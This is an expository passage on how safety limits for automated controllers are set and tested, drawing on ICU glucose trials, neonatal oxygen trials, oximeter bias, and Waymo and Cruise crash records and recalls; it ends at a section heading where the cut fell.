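Even with more than 2,000 participants, the model cannot show how much people differ, because it describes group patterns and because He and colleagues removed sets of ratings that did not fit the group's pattern for the event during quality control. Some of these ratings probably came from careless viewers, and some perhaps from people who really did feel differently. The researchers also did not compare felt risk with the real probability of a crash, which they say is outside the scope of their data.

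### Should felt safety be part of the requirement?

The practical reason to include felt safety in the requirements is that people who feel unsafe change what they do. A passenger who does not trust the car may stop using it, or grab the wheel at the wrong moment. Participants in the British workshops also worried that an overly cautious car could frustrate the drivers behind it into overtaking dangerously. A person with diabetes who feels unsafe with an insulin controller may switch it off. In each case the feeling changes the risk of injury, so an engineer who ignores it will misjudge that risk.

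If harm includes damage to anything people value, then frightening a cyclist is itself a harm, even if the car never touches her and the fear doesn't change anyone's behaviour.

However, a passenger's feeling of safety can change while the danger stays the same, as it did for the participant who had been warned about a collision. Passengers also cannot feel that the perception software has missed a cyclist in the dark, so a car with that fault may give a very smooth ride until it hits someone. A developer who tuned the car to please passengers could therefore improve their ratings without preventing any injuries. The passengers' reactions in the simulator were reasonable, since a pedestrian in the road does make a failure to stop more serious, but they could not judge how likely that failure was.

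The objection is a good reason not to treat people's feeling of safety as evidence that injuries are unlikely. It is a much weaker reason to reject a separate requirement that the ride feel safe, as long as the limits on injury take priority. Engineers could then widen a 1.5-metre gap because people find it frightening, but could not narrow it just because people feel safe.

Passengers dislike hard braking, but a car that always brakes gently needs a much longer following distance. Keeping that distance for the sake of comfort is reasonable in ordinary driving. In an emergency, the car has to brake as hard as it can, regardless of how it feels to passengers.

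Both experiments measured how safe people felt inside the car. A manufacturer who used only such data to choose the gap for overtaking a cyclist would learn what passengers find comfortable, but not how that gap feels to the cyclist.

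## Clinical trials that tested a safety limit

A survey can show how much risk people will accept, but not the glucose or oxygen level at which patients start to come to harm. Doctors can sometimes find that out by randomly assigning patients to different limits and counting the deaths and injuries in each group. Random assignment largely avoids the bias in hospital records, where sicker patients get different treatment, because the groups differ at the start only by chance.

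Doctors have run large trials of safety limits for glucose in intensive-care patients and oxygen in babies born very early, both of which automatic devices can control. The main trials enrolled more than 20,000 patients, but they still leave a good deal to judgement.

### Tight glucose control in intensive care

Severe illness raises blood glucose, even in people without diabetes, and patients with high glucose die more often. *Intensive insulin therapy in critically ill patients* (2001), by Greet Van den Berghe and colleagues in Leuven, Belgium, tested whether lowering glucose saves lives in 1,548 surgical patients. Half received enough insulin to keep their glucose between 80 and 110 mg/dL, roughly a healthy person's level before breakfast. The other half received insulin only when their glucose rose above 215 mg/dL. Tight control cut deaths in hospital by 34 per cent, from 10.9 to 7.2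 per cent of patients, or one fewer death for every 27 patients treated.

*Benefits and risks of tight glucose control in critically ill adults* (2008) pointed out that professional bodies soon recommended tight control, relying largely on this one trial. An American programme to improve surgical care adopted tight control as a measure of hospital quality. According to *Quantity Over Quality*, hospitals then began applying the measure to non-surgical patients, whom the trial had not included. *Intensive glucose control in critically ill adults* recounts that a second Leuven trial, of 1,200 such patients, had found fewer complications under tight control but no fewer deaths.

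The largest test of the recommendation at that time was the NICE-SUGAR trial. Finfer, Chittock and colleagues (2009), in *Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients*, randomly assigned 6,104 patients in 42 hospitals to a target of 81 to 108 mg/dL or a target of 180 or less. In the second group, staff started insulin above 180 and reduced it, then stopped it, below 144. Within 90 days, 829 of 3,010 patients had died under tight control and 751 of 3,012 under conventional control (27.5 and 24.9 per cent):

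829/3,010 − 751/3,012 = 0.026.

Tight control therefore led to about 26 extra deaths per 1,000 patients (95 per cent confidence interval 4 to 48). An insulin controller that followed the 2008 guidelines could have kept every patient within its limits and still caused deaths.

### Why the trials disagreed

Finfer and colleagues could not tell what had caused the extra deaths. Severe hypoglycemia (blood glucose of 40 mg/dL or less) affected 206 patients under tight control and 15 under conventional control. Tight control therefore had 191 more patients with severe hypoglycemia, and it had 78 more deaths, so hypoglycemia could explain all the extra deaths only if it killed about two in five of those 191 patients. Other possible causes the researchers considered were the lower glucose level itself, the larger doses of insulin and features of the trial's method.

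If episodes of severe low blood sugar caused the harm, a controller that avoided them might safely aim for 81 to 108 mg/dL, but if large doses of insulin caused it, a more precise controller would not help.

Differences in feeding may explain part of the disagreement. The Leuven doctors fed many patients early through a vein, which raises glucose sharply, so insulin may partly have corrected a problem that the feeding caused. Most patients in NICE-SUGAR received food through the gut. The conventional groups also started insulin at different glucose levels, 215 mg/dL in Leuven and 180 in NICE-SUGAR, but their average morning glucose was similar (153 and 145), so this difference probably explains less than it seems to.

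Gunst, Debaveye and colleagues (2023), including Van den Berghe, tried to remove both suspected causes in *Tight Blood-Glucose Control without Early Parenteral Nutrition in the ICU*. They fed none of their 9,230 patients through a vein during the first week, and used a computer algorithm to set the insulin dose for tight control.

| | Leuven, 2001 | NICE-SUGAR, 2009 | Gunst and colleagues, 2023 |
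|---|---|---|---|
| Tight target, mg/dL | 80–110 | 81–108 | 80–110 |
| Other group got insulin above | 215 | 180 | 215 |
| Severe lows, tight and other | 5.1% and 0.8% | 6.8% and 0.5% | 1.0% and 0.7% |
| Deaths, tight and other | 7.2% and 10.9% | 27.5% and 24.9% | 10.5% and 10.1% |

The Leuven figures are for deaths in hospital, and the others are for deaths within 90 days. In the 2023 trial, tight control did not reduce deaths or the time patients needed intensive care, although severe kidney injury and one kind of liver problem appeared less common. A rough calculation from the death rates gives a range of 8 fewer to 16 more deaths per 1,000 patients, which overlaps with the NICE-SUGAR range.

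These results fit the idea that severely low blood sugar caused much of the harm in NICE-SUGAR, and that the benefit in Leuven depended on how doctors fed their patients. They don't prove it, because the patients in 2023 were also much less likely to die and intensive care had changed in many other ways.

Adigbli, Li and colleagues (2024) pooled individual patients' data in *A patient-level meta-analysis of intensive glucose control in critically ill adults*. They found that 27.3 per cent of patients had died under tight control and 26.8 per cent under conventional control. Severe low blood sugar was more than three times as common under tight control, and they found no group of patients that benefited from it.

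Each patient may need a different limit, because someone whose glucose has been high for years may do badly at a level that is normal for others. Furler, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *HbA1c-based personalization of glucose management in critical illness*, used the records of 3,541 patients at a Melbourne hospital to estimate what would happen if doctors kept each patient near their usual level. They estimated death rates of 6.56 per cent for personal targets, 6.52 per cent for a common target of 144 to 180 mg/dL and 6.46 per cent for usual care. They did not randomise anyone, so the estimates depend on their statistical model having allowed for how ill each patient was. *Accuracy of continuous glucose monitoring in critically ill patients* describes a trial in which patients with type 2 diabetes did no better with a looser target of about 180 to 252 mg/dL. With the looser target 29.5 per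 cent died, against 24.9 per cent with a standard target, but the trial had only a few hundred patients and chance could easily account for the difference.

Guidelines now generally recommend keeping blood glucose between 140 and 180 mg/dL in intensive care, according to *Intensive Care Unit Acquired Weakness as a Modifiable Organ Dysfunction*. Finfer and colleagues took the figure of 180 from surveys of what doctors in Australia, New Zealand and Canada already did. Their trial, NICE-SUGAR, showed that this practice was safer than tight control in the patients they studied, but it gave no evidence that harm begins at 180. Guideline writers then extended a similar range to patients on ordinary wards, as *Screening and management of hospital hyperglycemia in non-critical patients* explains, although NICE-SUGAR included no such patients.

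### Oxygen for preterm infants

Babies born before 28 weeks of pregnancy often need extra oxygen. Too little can kill them or damage the brain, while too much can injure the lungs and disturb the growth of blood vessels in the retina. The eye disease that results, retinopathy of prematurity, can cause blindness. Doctors adjust the supply to keep oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin that carries oxygen, within a target range.

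When doctors in the 1950s learned that oxygen could blind premature babies, they restricted it. *Oxygen saturation targets in neonatal care* cites an estimate that this led to 16 additional deaths for every case of blindness it prevented. It also cites a later analysis of five early trials that found no increase in deaths. These findings conflict, and doctors at the time could not monitor saturation continuously, so it is uncertain how many deaths, if any, the restriction caused.

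Modern researchers needed a very large trial to do better. According to the protocol, *NeOProM*, detecting a difference of 4 percentage points in death or severe disability would take over 5,000 infants, and only about 1 per cent of births are this early. Five research groups therefore planned similar trials and agreed to pool their data before any of them had results. They randomly assigned 4,965 infants to a saturation of 85–89 or 91–95 per cent, as *Supplemental Oxygen in the Newborn* reports. Lisa Askie and colleagues published the pooled results in 2018:

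| Outcome | Target 85–89% | Target 91–95% | Effect of the lower target per 1,000 infants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death by 18–24 months | 19.9% | 17.1% | 28 more |
| Severe bowel disease | 9.2% | 6.9% | 23 more |
| Eye disease needing treatment | 10.9% | 14.9% | 40 fewer |

Infants with the lower target were also about a fifth less likely to be receiving extra oxygen at 36 weeks, according to *Strategies for the prevention of bronchopulmonary dysplasia*.

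Somebody has to weigh these harms against each other. Suppose a death counts as 1, a case of severe bowel disease as n and a case of treated eye disease as e. Leaving the lungs aside, the lower target is better only if

40e > 28 + 23n.

Even if we ignore bowel disease, treated eye disease would have to be at least 0.7 times as bad as death to justify the lower range. Treatment usually saves at least some sight, so most parents would probably choose the higher range. That choice seems right, but it depends on how people value sight and life as well as on the data.

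The main outcome, which the researchers had chosen in advance, shows how much the weights matter. It combined death with major disability, counting them equally, and did not differ significantly between the two targets, so a doctor who relied on that result alone could have picked either range.

The balance may also differ from place to place. Suppose that only 6 per cent of these infants die in a hospital using the higher target, and that the lower target raises the risk of death by the same proportion as in the trials. The lower target would then cause about 10 extra deaths per 1,000 instead of 28. If the eye disease figures stayed the same, and still ignoring bowel disease, the lower target would be the better choice for anyone who considered treated eye disease more than a quarter as bad as death. *Similar adverse outcome rates with high or low oxygen saturation targets* (Willgerodt,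 Bührer and colleagues, 2023) did find little difference between the two kinds of target in a part of Germany where few of these infants die.

Some doctors prefer a compromise of 88 to 92 per cent. It may be a good one, but none of the five trials assigned infants to that range.

Staff still have to choose the target range when they use an automatic oxygen controller. The device reads the baby's saturation every few seconds and adjusts the oxygen in the air supply. In trials, it has kept infants within the range for more of the time than nurses did by hand. In the five trials that compared target ranges, the two groups' actual saturations overlapped considerably because nurses could not hold every baby within the assigned range. A machine that held babies at 85–89 per cent more strictly might therefore do more harm than those trials measured.

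### When the reading is wrong

An oxygen controller usually gets its reading from a pulse oximeter, which shines light through a finger or a baby's foot and estimates oxygen saturation from how much light the blood absorbs. Skin pigment also absorbs light. Nearly 40 years ago, researchers first reported that oximeters performed worse in people with darker skin, according to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*.

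In 2020 Michael Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings from American hospital patients with measurements of arterial blood taken at about the same time. When the oximeter showed 92 to 96 per cent, which most doctors would find reassuring, the true saturation at one hospital was below 88 per cent in about 12 per cent of cases for Black patients and 4 per cent for white patients. The study grouped people by recorded race, which is only a rough guide to skin colour.

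If an oximeter reads 3 points too high on a particular baby, a controller that keeps the reading between 91 and 95 will keep the true saturation between 88 and 92. The controller meets its constraint exactly, but the baby spends much of the time below the range the doctors chose. Raising the target by 3 points for everyone would correct this baby's saturation but give too much oxygen to babies whose readings are accurate. A blood sample can reveal the error for one patient, but that error may change with the patient's circulation.

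The neonatal trials also depended on oximeters, so they tested a range of readings on particular devices. Partway through, the British and Australian researchers discovered that their oximeters' software produced too few readings between 87 and 90 per cent, and the manufacturer corrected it. Among the 1,187 infants treated using the corrected software, 23.1 per cent died with the lower target and 15.9 per cent with the higher one. The researchers had seen no such difference with the original software, although the targets were the same.

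The FDA first warned about oximeter accuracy in 2021 (MedTech Dive). The following year, its advisers pointed out that the devices performed differently on darker skin (Healio, 2025). In January 2025 the agency proposed stricter testing in a draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*. Its 2013 guidance had recommended testing an oximeter on at least 10 people, including at least two with dark skin. The draft raises the recommended minimum to 150 people across the range of skin tones. It also recommends that manufacturers classify skin tone both by eye, on the Monk Skin Tone scale, and with an objective measurement, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. The guidance was still a draft in April 2026, and even a final version would not bind manufacturers.

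Better testing would show how much an oximeter's error differs between groups. The FDA, or whoever designs the controller, would still have to decide how large a difference is acceptable.

### Where insulin controllers get their targets

Unlike intensive-care patients, people with diabetes who use an automatic insulin controller at home may live with its target for decades. Every few minutes the controller predicts the user's glucose and adjusts the insulin to bring it towards the target. Most manufacturers offer a choice of targets. The MiniMed 780G has settings of 100, 110 and 120 mg/dL, the Omnipod 5 went on sale in 2022 with settings from 110 to 150, and CamAPS FX allows roughly 80 to 200. Users can usually also set a higher target for exercise, because exercise lowers glucose.

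The glucose range of 70 to 180 mg/dL serves mainly to judge the results. In 2019 an international panel of specialists recommended that most adults with diabetes spend more than 70 per cent of their time in that range, less than 4 per cent below 70 mg/dL and less than 1 per cent below 54 mg/dL. For older or frail people, the panel tolerated more high glucose to reduce lows, because a low can cause a dangerous fall. It accepted half the time in range but allowed less than 1 per cent below 70 mg/dL.

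The best evidence on long-term harm comes from an American and Canadian trial of 1,441 people with type 1 diabetes, which reported its results in 1993. Intensive treatment greatly reduced damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves, but roughly tripled the rate of severely low blood glucose. The trial compared treatments and did not test the range of 70 to 180. In 2019 Roy Beck and colleagues reanalysed its glucose records, which participants had collected by testing seven times on one day every three months. For every 10 percentage points less time in range, the rate of worsening eye disease was 64 per cent higher and the rate of early kidney damage was 40 per cent higher.

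This is good evidence that high glucose does lasting damage, but much weaker evidence for the exact limit. People who spend more time below 180 generally also spend more time below 160 and 200, so the same records would support several upper limits. People without diabetes seldom go above 140, and some specialists would prefer that limit. A lower limit could reduce long-term damage, but staying below it may take more insulin and cause more episodes of low glucose.

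ISO 14971 leaves the manufacturer to decide how much risk a benefit justifies, and an adjustable target lets the user and her doctor make part of that decision. A person who lives alone and no longer notices lows might choose 120, while someone who worries more about her eyesight might choose 100. Giving the user this choice makes sense because the harm falls mainly on her. But a user who wants lower glucose than the controller allows can get around the setting by reporting carbohydrates she hasn't eaten, so that the controller gives insulin for them. The manufacturer's trial provides little evidence about the risk to someone who does this regularly.

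### What a trial can establish

A randomised trial can show that one way of controlling a quantity leads to fewer deaths than another, in patients like those who took part. It tests the limit together with the staff, the sensor and the algorithm. Finfer and colleagues acknowledged that their result might be due to a specific effect of their dosing algorithm, so a manufacturer cannot assume that the result applies to a different controller.

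A trial that compares two widely separated limits also doesn't test the values between them. NICE-SUGAR needed about 6,100 patients to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 3.8 percentage points in the death rate. The number of patients required is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting a difference of 1 point would take about 88,000. Nobody is likely to run a trial that large to choose between 140 and 150 mg/dL, so the engineer who has to set the limit will be relying on judgement.

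Small groups within a trial raise the same problem. Among patients with serious injuries in NICE-SUGAR, fewer died under tight glucose control (41 of 421) than under conventional control (57 of 465), although more died under tight control in the trial overall. The groups were small enough for this to be chance, but Finfer and colleagues could not rule out that some patients benefit. *Optimising glycaemic control in cardiac surgery* reports that a later trial of heart bypass surgery found fewer complications under tighter control only in patients without diabetes, but that trial had just 302 patients.

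Rare harms are the hardest to measure. In 2019 Sue Brown and colleagues reported a six-month trial of an automatic insulin controller, Control-IQ. The 112 people who used it increased the time their blood glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL from 61 to 71 per cent, and none had a severe low. But the trial covered only 56 patient-years of use, so with 95 per cent confidence it rules out only rates higher than about one severe low every 19 patient-years. A manufacturer that set its limit at one per 100 patient-years would need about 300 patient-years without a severe low to show that the device met it, and a limit of one per 1,000 would require about 3,000. Records from ordinary users can supply that much experience once the device is on sale, but they lack a randomised comparison group, and some users who have a severe low will never report it.

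## What fleet data and incidents show about automated driving

Nobody has run a randomised trial of driverless cars, so the evidence comes from companies' records of the distance their cars have driven and the crashes they have had. Researchers compare these with police records of human drivers in the same cities. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has published far more of this data than its rivals. Its record is now long enough for researchers to assess ordinary crashes, but it is less informative about deaths, which are much rarer, and about dangerous driving that seldom ends in a crash.

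### How many miles without a death?

A fleet must drive about 3/r miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher than r per mile. This is because a fleet that averages r deaths per mile has a chance of about e^(−rn) of driving n miles without one, and that chance falls to 5 per cent when rn is about 3. Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to American roads in *Driving to Safety* (2016). *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a fleet would need 275 million miles without a death to match the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence before a car's release.

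A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. A fleet that is safer than human drivers can also easily fail the test. One that is 20 per cent safer has only a 9 per cent chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, and one that is ten times as safe has only a 74 per cent chance. The fleet that is 20 per cent safer would have to drive more than 10 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of being shown to be any safer than human drivers.

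All this assumes a constant rate, but developers keep changing the software. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because splitting them would reduce statistical power, and it points out that researchers do the same when they study automatic braking. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the cars' record so far, but it can hide a bad release. Suppose one release had tripled the rate of injury crashes for 40 million of Waymo's 271 million miles. The overall rate would have risen from 0.67 to about 0.87 per million miles, still 77 per cent below the company's human benchmark of 3.77.

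The inference is also weaker for new cities. Waymo's figures for Atlanta show 100 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers have, but Waymo had driven only 8.6 million miles there. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, and a fleet no safer than they are would have none about 15 per cent of the time. None of the five cities in the comparison gets much snow, so the record contains almost no evidence about driving in snow.

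### What the crash records show

The best independent check so far comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. The institute paid for *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint that compares Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in four cities. The crash data come from reports that companies must send to NHTSA, but the mileage figures are Waymo's own, because no national rule requires operators to report mileage. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had 41 driverless crashes in the same data that were possibly serious enough to report to the police, but nobody outside the company can say whether that was a high rate.

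| | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 50 million, 2021–2024 | 271.3 million, to June 2026 |
| Cities | Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin | The same, and Atlanta |
| Human benchmark | All drivers in the wider urban areas | Drivers in the same counties, weighted towards the districts where Waymo drives most |
| Crashes people would report to the police | 68% fewer (95% interval 60–75%) | Not a headline measure |
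| Crashes with an injury | 81% fewer (68–89%) | 82% fewer |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | No separate comparison | 95% fewer |

Both comparisons leave out motorways. Waymo's last figure is based on about 3 crashes, when human drivers would have had about 58. If the human figure is treated as exact, a rough 95 per cent interval for the reduction in crashes is 85 to 99 per cent.

Comparing robotaxis fairly with human drivers takes judgement. Until 2025 robotaxi companies had to report almost any contact, while people leave around half of their crashes unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). So Teoh and colleagues read the description of every robotaxi crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes of any severity. Counting them all would have put Waymo's rate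 83 per cent above the police-reported human rate, while counting only the 25 that the researchers felt sure would have been reported would have put it 88 per cent below. They made the cautious choice and counted 39 doubtful cases as well as the 25.

The human benchmark is just as sensitive. In San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo's figure includes an allowance for unreported injury crashes, which raises it by about half. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from geography, since Teoh and colleagues included Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo gave most weight to the crowded streets where its cars drive. The two analyses agree closely on the overall reduction in injuries, but they may not agree about any one city. In Austin, Teoh and colleagues found a Waymo crash rate 3 per cent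 above the human one, based on only two crashes.

About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty, so fewer people could be injured. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off an airbag were also 82 per cent rarer.

A longer record has made the evidence on cyclists much stronger. Teoh and colleagues found only three crashes with cyclists, a rate 19 per cent above the human rate, but their interval ran from 62 per cent below the human rate to 3.7 times that rate. By June 2026 Waymo had counted 9 crashes that injured a cyclist, where human drivers would have had about 65. This is strong evidence that the cars seldom injure cyclists, but crash counts don't measure how much room the cars leave when passing them.

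Both comparisons use the average of all drivers, not the careful and competent driver that British law and the UN rules require. Teoh and colleagues caution that a crash rate below that average does not make a fleet "safe". Waymo compares its cars with a sober driver whose eyes are on the hazard, but only in other work, such as its studies of collision avoidance. It can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

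The record on deaths is still thin. In the IIHS data, human drivers were in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. (This is higher than the national death rate partly because a crash between two cars counts once for each car.) At that rate, Waymo would have had about 1.1 fatal crashes in its 50 million miles. It had none, but about one in three fleets no safer than human drivers would also have had none. Over 271 million miles, the same rate would give about six, so a very low count would start to be evidence that Waymo's rate is lower. However, Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because it considers its mileage too small to detect a significant difference. Its count is also no longer zero. In January 2025, a speeding car ran into stopped traffic in San Francisco that included an empty Waymo, and a man in another car died. The Waymo did nothing to cause the crash,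 but a count of all fatal crashes must include it.

### Dangerous driving that crash rates miss

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, and stay stopped. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a bus, then drove on before the bus had folded in its stop arm. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, explains the cause. Waymo had programmed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August it released software that predicted other vehicles' movements in a new way. With that software, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes classified itself as an obstruction and moved off to get out of the way.

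Waymo updated all 3,067 affected systems between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions, so these events would not show up in a comparison of crash rates. Before deciding on a recall, its safety board looked at, among other things, how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

Here the requirement was clear, but the cars did not meet it because a less important rule overrode the correct one Waymo had written. Designers can catch such conflicts by ranking their rules explicitly, but only if they think of the situations in which the rules conflict. This conflict did not appear until a change to the prediction software triggered it.

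A remote assistant's error soon emerged as a second cause. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus, and its software sent an assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate. Five human drivers passed the same bus. The robotaxi's behaviour was ordinary compared with theirs, but a careful driver would have remained stopped.

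By then, the Austin school district had complained of 19 violations, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November to reassure it about the software, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, judged that the recall had not fully fixed the problem. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents it knew of happened after Waymo had installed the remedy. Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

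The record in construction zones is more mixed. In April 2026 six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned freeway works. On 18 May seven more, in the San Francisco Bay Area, drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the cars did not always recognise the works and sometimes gave priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo suspended freeway driving, changed the software in June and resumed on 25 June. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that in November California barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after repeated incidents, and that Waymo stopped using freeways across the United States and filed another recall over closed lanes.

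A sign that closes a ramp sets a clear requirement. But the boundary of a coned-off area can be ambiguous, and a car may sometimes be right to enter the area, for instance to avoid a stationary lorry. The engineers needed to rank these two hazards, and traffic law doesn't rank them. The published crash comparisons leave out motorways, so even the 271 million miles provide no evidence about how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers there.

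Requirements for how driverless cars should behave around emergency crews are often vague or missing. In the first eight months of 2023, San Francisco's fire department logged more than 50 cases of driverless cars getting in its way. That August, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine on an emergency call, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to halve its fleet. Traffic law requires drivers to make way for a siren, but it covers driving around an active fire in much less detail. A car that delays an ambulance by four minutes may cause serious harm, but crash databases don't record it.

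Another of Waymo's recalls, in November 2026, concerned manual traffic control. One of its cars was following an officer's directions at a junction when something briefly hid the officer, and a collision followed. Drivers clearly have a duty to obey an officer, but that duty does not cover what to do if the officer disappears from view while they are following directions. People improvise, usually by slowing down and looking for the officer. Engineers have to foresee the case and write a rule for it, or train the car on enough examples.

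Two other events in 2026 raised safety questions that depend on terms nobody had made measurable. In January a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA is examining whether the car used "appropriate caution" so close to a school, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*. Investigators will have to decide how slowly a careful driver would have gone. In April an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded section of a 40 mph road, and the company recalled 3,791 vehicles, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect: a car might slow but not stop for a "potentially untraversable" flooded lane. Whether a car can get through depends on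 the water's depth and the force of its current, and a camera that sees only the surface can't measure either directly.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street in central San Francisco against the signal when a human driver hit her and drove away. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked hard but hit her and stopped with her underneath. The car then moved off again and dragged her about 6 metres, at up to 7 mph, before stopping again. She survived with severe injuries.

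The second movement was a response that Cruise had programmed. After a crash or a fault, an automated car is supposed to reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable state in which further harm is unlikely. Cruise had programmed its cars to stay put after some kinds of crash and to pull over after others. The software misclassified this collision as a side impact, which called for pulling over. Engineers from Exponent, a firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the woman's legs were in view of one camera the whole time, but the software did not keep track of her.

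Pulling over after a crash is usually the right rule. A car standing in a traffic lane is likely to get hit, and nearly half of the injury crashes in Waymo's record are front-to-rear collisions between two vehicles. The rule fails when somebody is under the car. An exception for that case would not have helped, because the software did not register that the woman was there. A fallback rule of this kind applies just after a collision, when the car's information about its surroundings is least reliable.

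A workable exception would have to depend on something the car can detect. For example, the car could stay where it is after any contact that might have involved a pedestrian, until a human has checked. Teoh and colleagues found 39 robotaxi crashes involving a pedestrian, and judged 33 too minor for anyone to have called the police. Most stops under this rule would therefore block a lane after only minor contact, and occasionally one would block an ambulance. Most people would accept that to prevent a pedestrian from being dragged, but somebody at the company has to make that trade-off before the crash.

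Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed their software to keep them still in such cases. It estimated that without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could have happened once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver. By the 3/r rule, a fleet would need between 30 million and 300 million miles free of such crashes to show that the rate had fallen below that estimate. No realistic amount of test driving would have been likely to reveal the fault. Hazard analysts routinely ask whether a command would be dangerous if given, so an analyst might have found the fault in an afternoon by asking what happens if the car pulls over when it should stay still.

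Cruise's conduct after the crash damaged the company more than the crash itself. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and officials complained that the company had not told them about the dragging. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service that December. An assurance process that relies on monitoring after release cannot work if the operator conceals the results.

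### Is safer on average enough?

In 2017 a German government ethics commission said that authorities should license automated driving only if it was expected to reduce harm compared with human driving, which the commission called "a positive balance of risks". Engineers now call this standard positive risk balance. They apply it by comparing the total harm that automated cars cause with the harm that human drivers would have caused on the same journeys. Waymo has strong evidence that it meets the standard for injuries on the city streets where it operates.

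Koopman, a safety engineer, and William Widen, a law professor, do not think fewer deaths overall would be enough. Their other conditions include that automated cars must not shift risk onto vulnerable people, must not drive in a way that would be negligent for a human driver, and must follow the industry's safety standards. If automated cars halved a city's road deaths but killed more pedestrians, Koopman and Widen would still object, because the cars would make their riders safer by endangering people who never chose to ride in them. The British draft principles contain a similar condition, although Britain has refused to set a numerical target.

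The condition about negligence applies to the school bus incidents. A human driver who illegally passed a school bus could not defend himself by pointing to years without a crash. American recall law is similar, since Waymo had to correct the defect no matter how many injuries its cars had prevented elsewhere.

The Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road-safety offices, takes nearly the opposite view. Its chief executive, Jonathan Adkins, complained that people expect automated cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the human record, according to GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*. Smart Cities Dive reported that he wants the public to judge the technology by data from millions of miles, not by one viral video or isolated incident. He is right that a single crash is weak evidence about a crash rate. But a robotaxi's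 mistake, unlike a human driver's, may reveal a fault in thousands of cars that run the same software. The event of 22 September 2025, for example, appeared isolated until engineers investigated it.

A stricter proposal would require automated cars to be ten times safer than people on average and never worse in any operational design domain, meaning any set of roads, weather and other conditions in which they are designed to drive themselves. The second requirement would prevent a good record on quiet streets from hiding a bad one on motorways. If the measure is deaths, though, both requirements are very hard to test. Showing a tenfold improvement takes about 2.75 billion miles without a death. Showing that the cars are no worse than people takes 275 million such miles in each domain, or 5.5 billion for twenty domains.

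Even a fleet that really was ten times safer everywhere would probably fail. It would have a 74 per cent chance of a clean record in each domain, but only about 1 chance in 400 of a clean record in all twenty. The regulator would also have to decide how finely to divide the domains. A single "city streets" domain would hide what happens at school buses, while a separate domain for school buses would never accumulate enough miles. Injury crashes are much more frequent than deaths, so a regulator could apply the rule to them much sooner. For anything rarer, "never worse" works better as an aim for designers and investigators than as a statistical test.

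The main objection to all these extra conditions is that delay also leads to deaths. In 2024, 39,345 people died on American roads. If automated cars did all the driving and were only 10 per cent safer than human drivers, they would prevent nearly 4,000 deaths a year. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that compared releasing cars slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years for much safer ones, and found that early release would prevent more harm.

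The argument is sound but limited, because early fleets do very little of the driving. At the average death rate on American roads, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a perfect fleet would have saved only about three lives. Nearly all the harm from delay would come later, and its size depends on how much an early start speeds up later growth. A careless start can slow that growth instead. Teoh and colleagues note that two notorious crashes, the one in San Francisco and a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, were enough to shut down the programmes responsible.

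Regulators can often avoid choosing between delay and danger by restricting a fleet only in the situations where it has shown a fault. The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads at times when children get on and off school buses. California's ban in November 2026 covered freeways but not city streets, where the evidence for the cars' safety is strongest.

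## What plant accidents and deployed controllers show about operating limits

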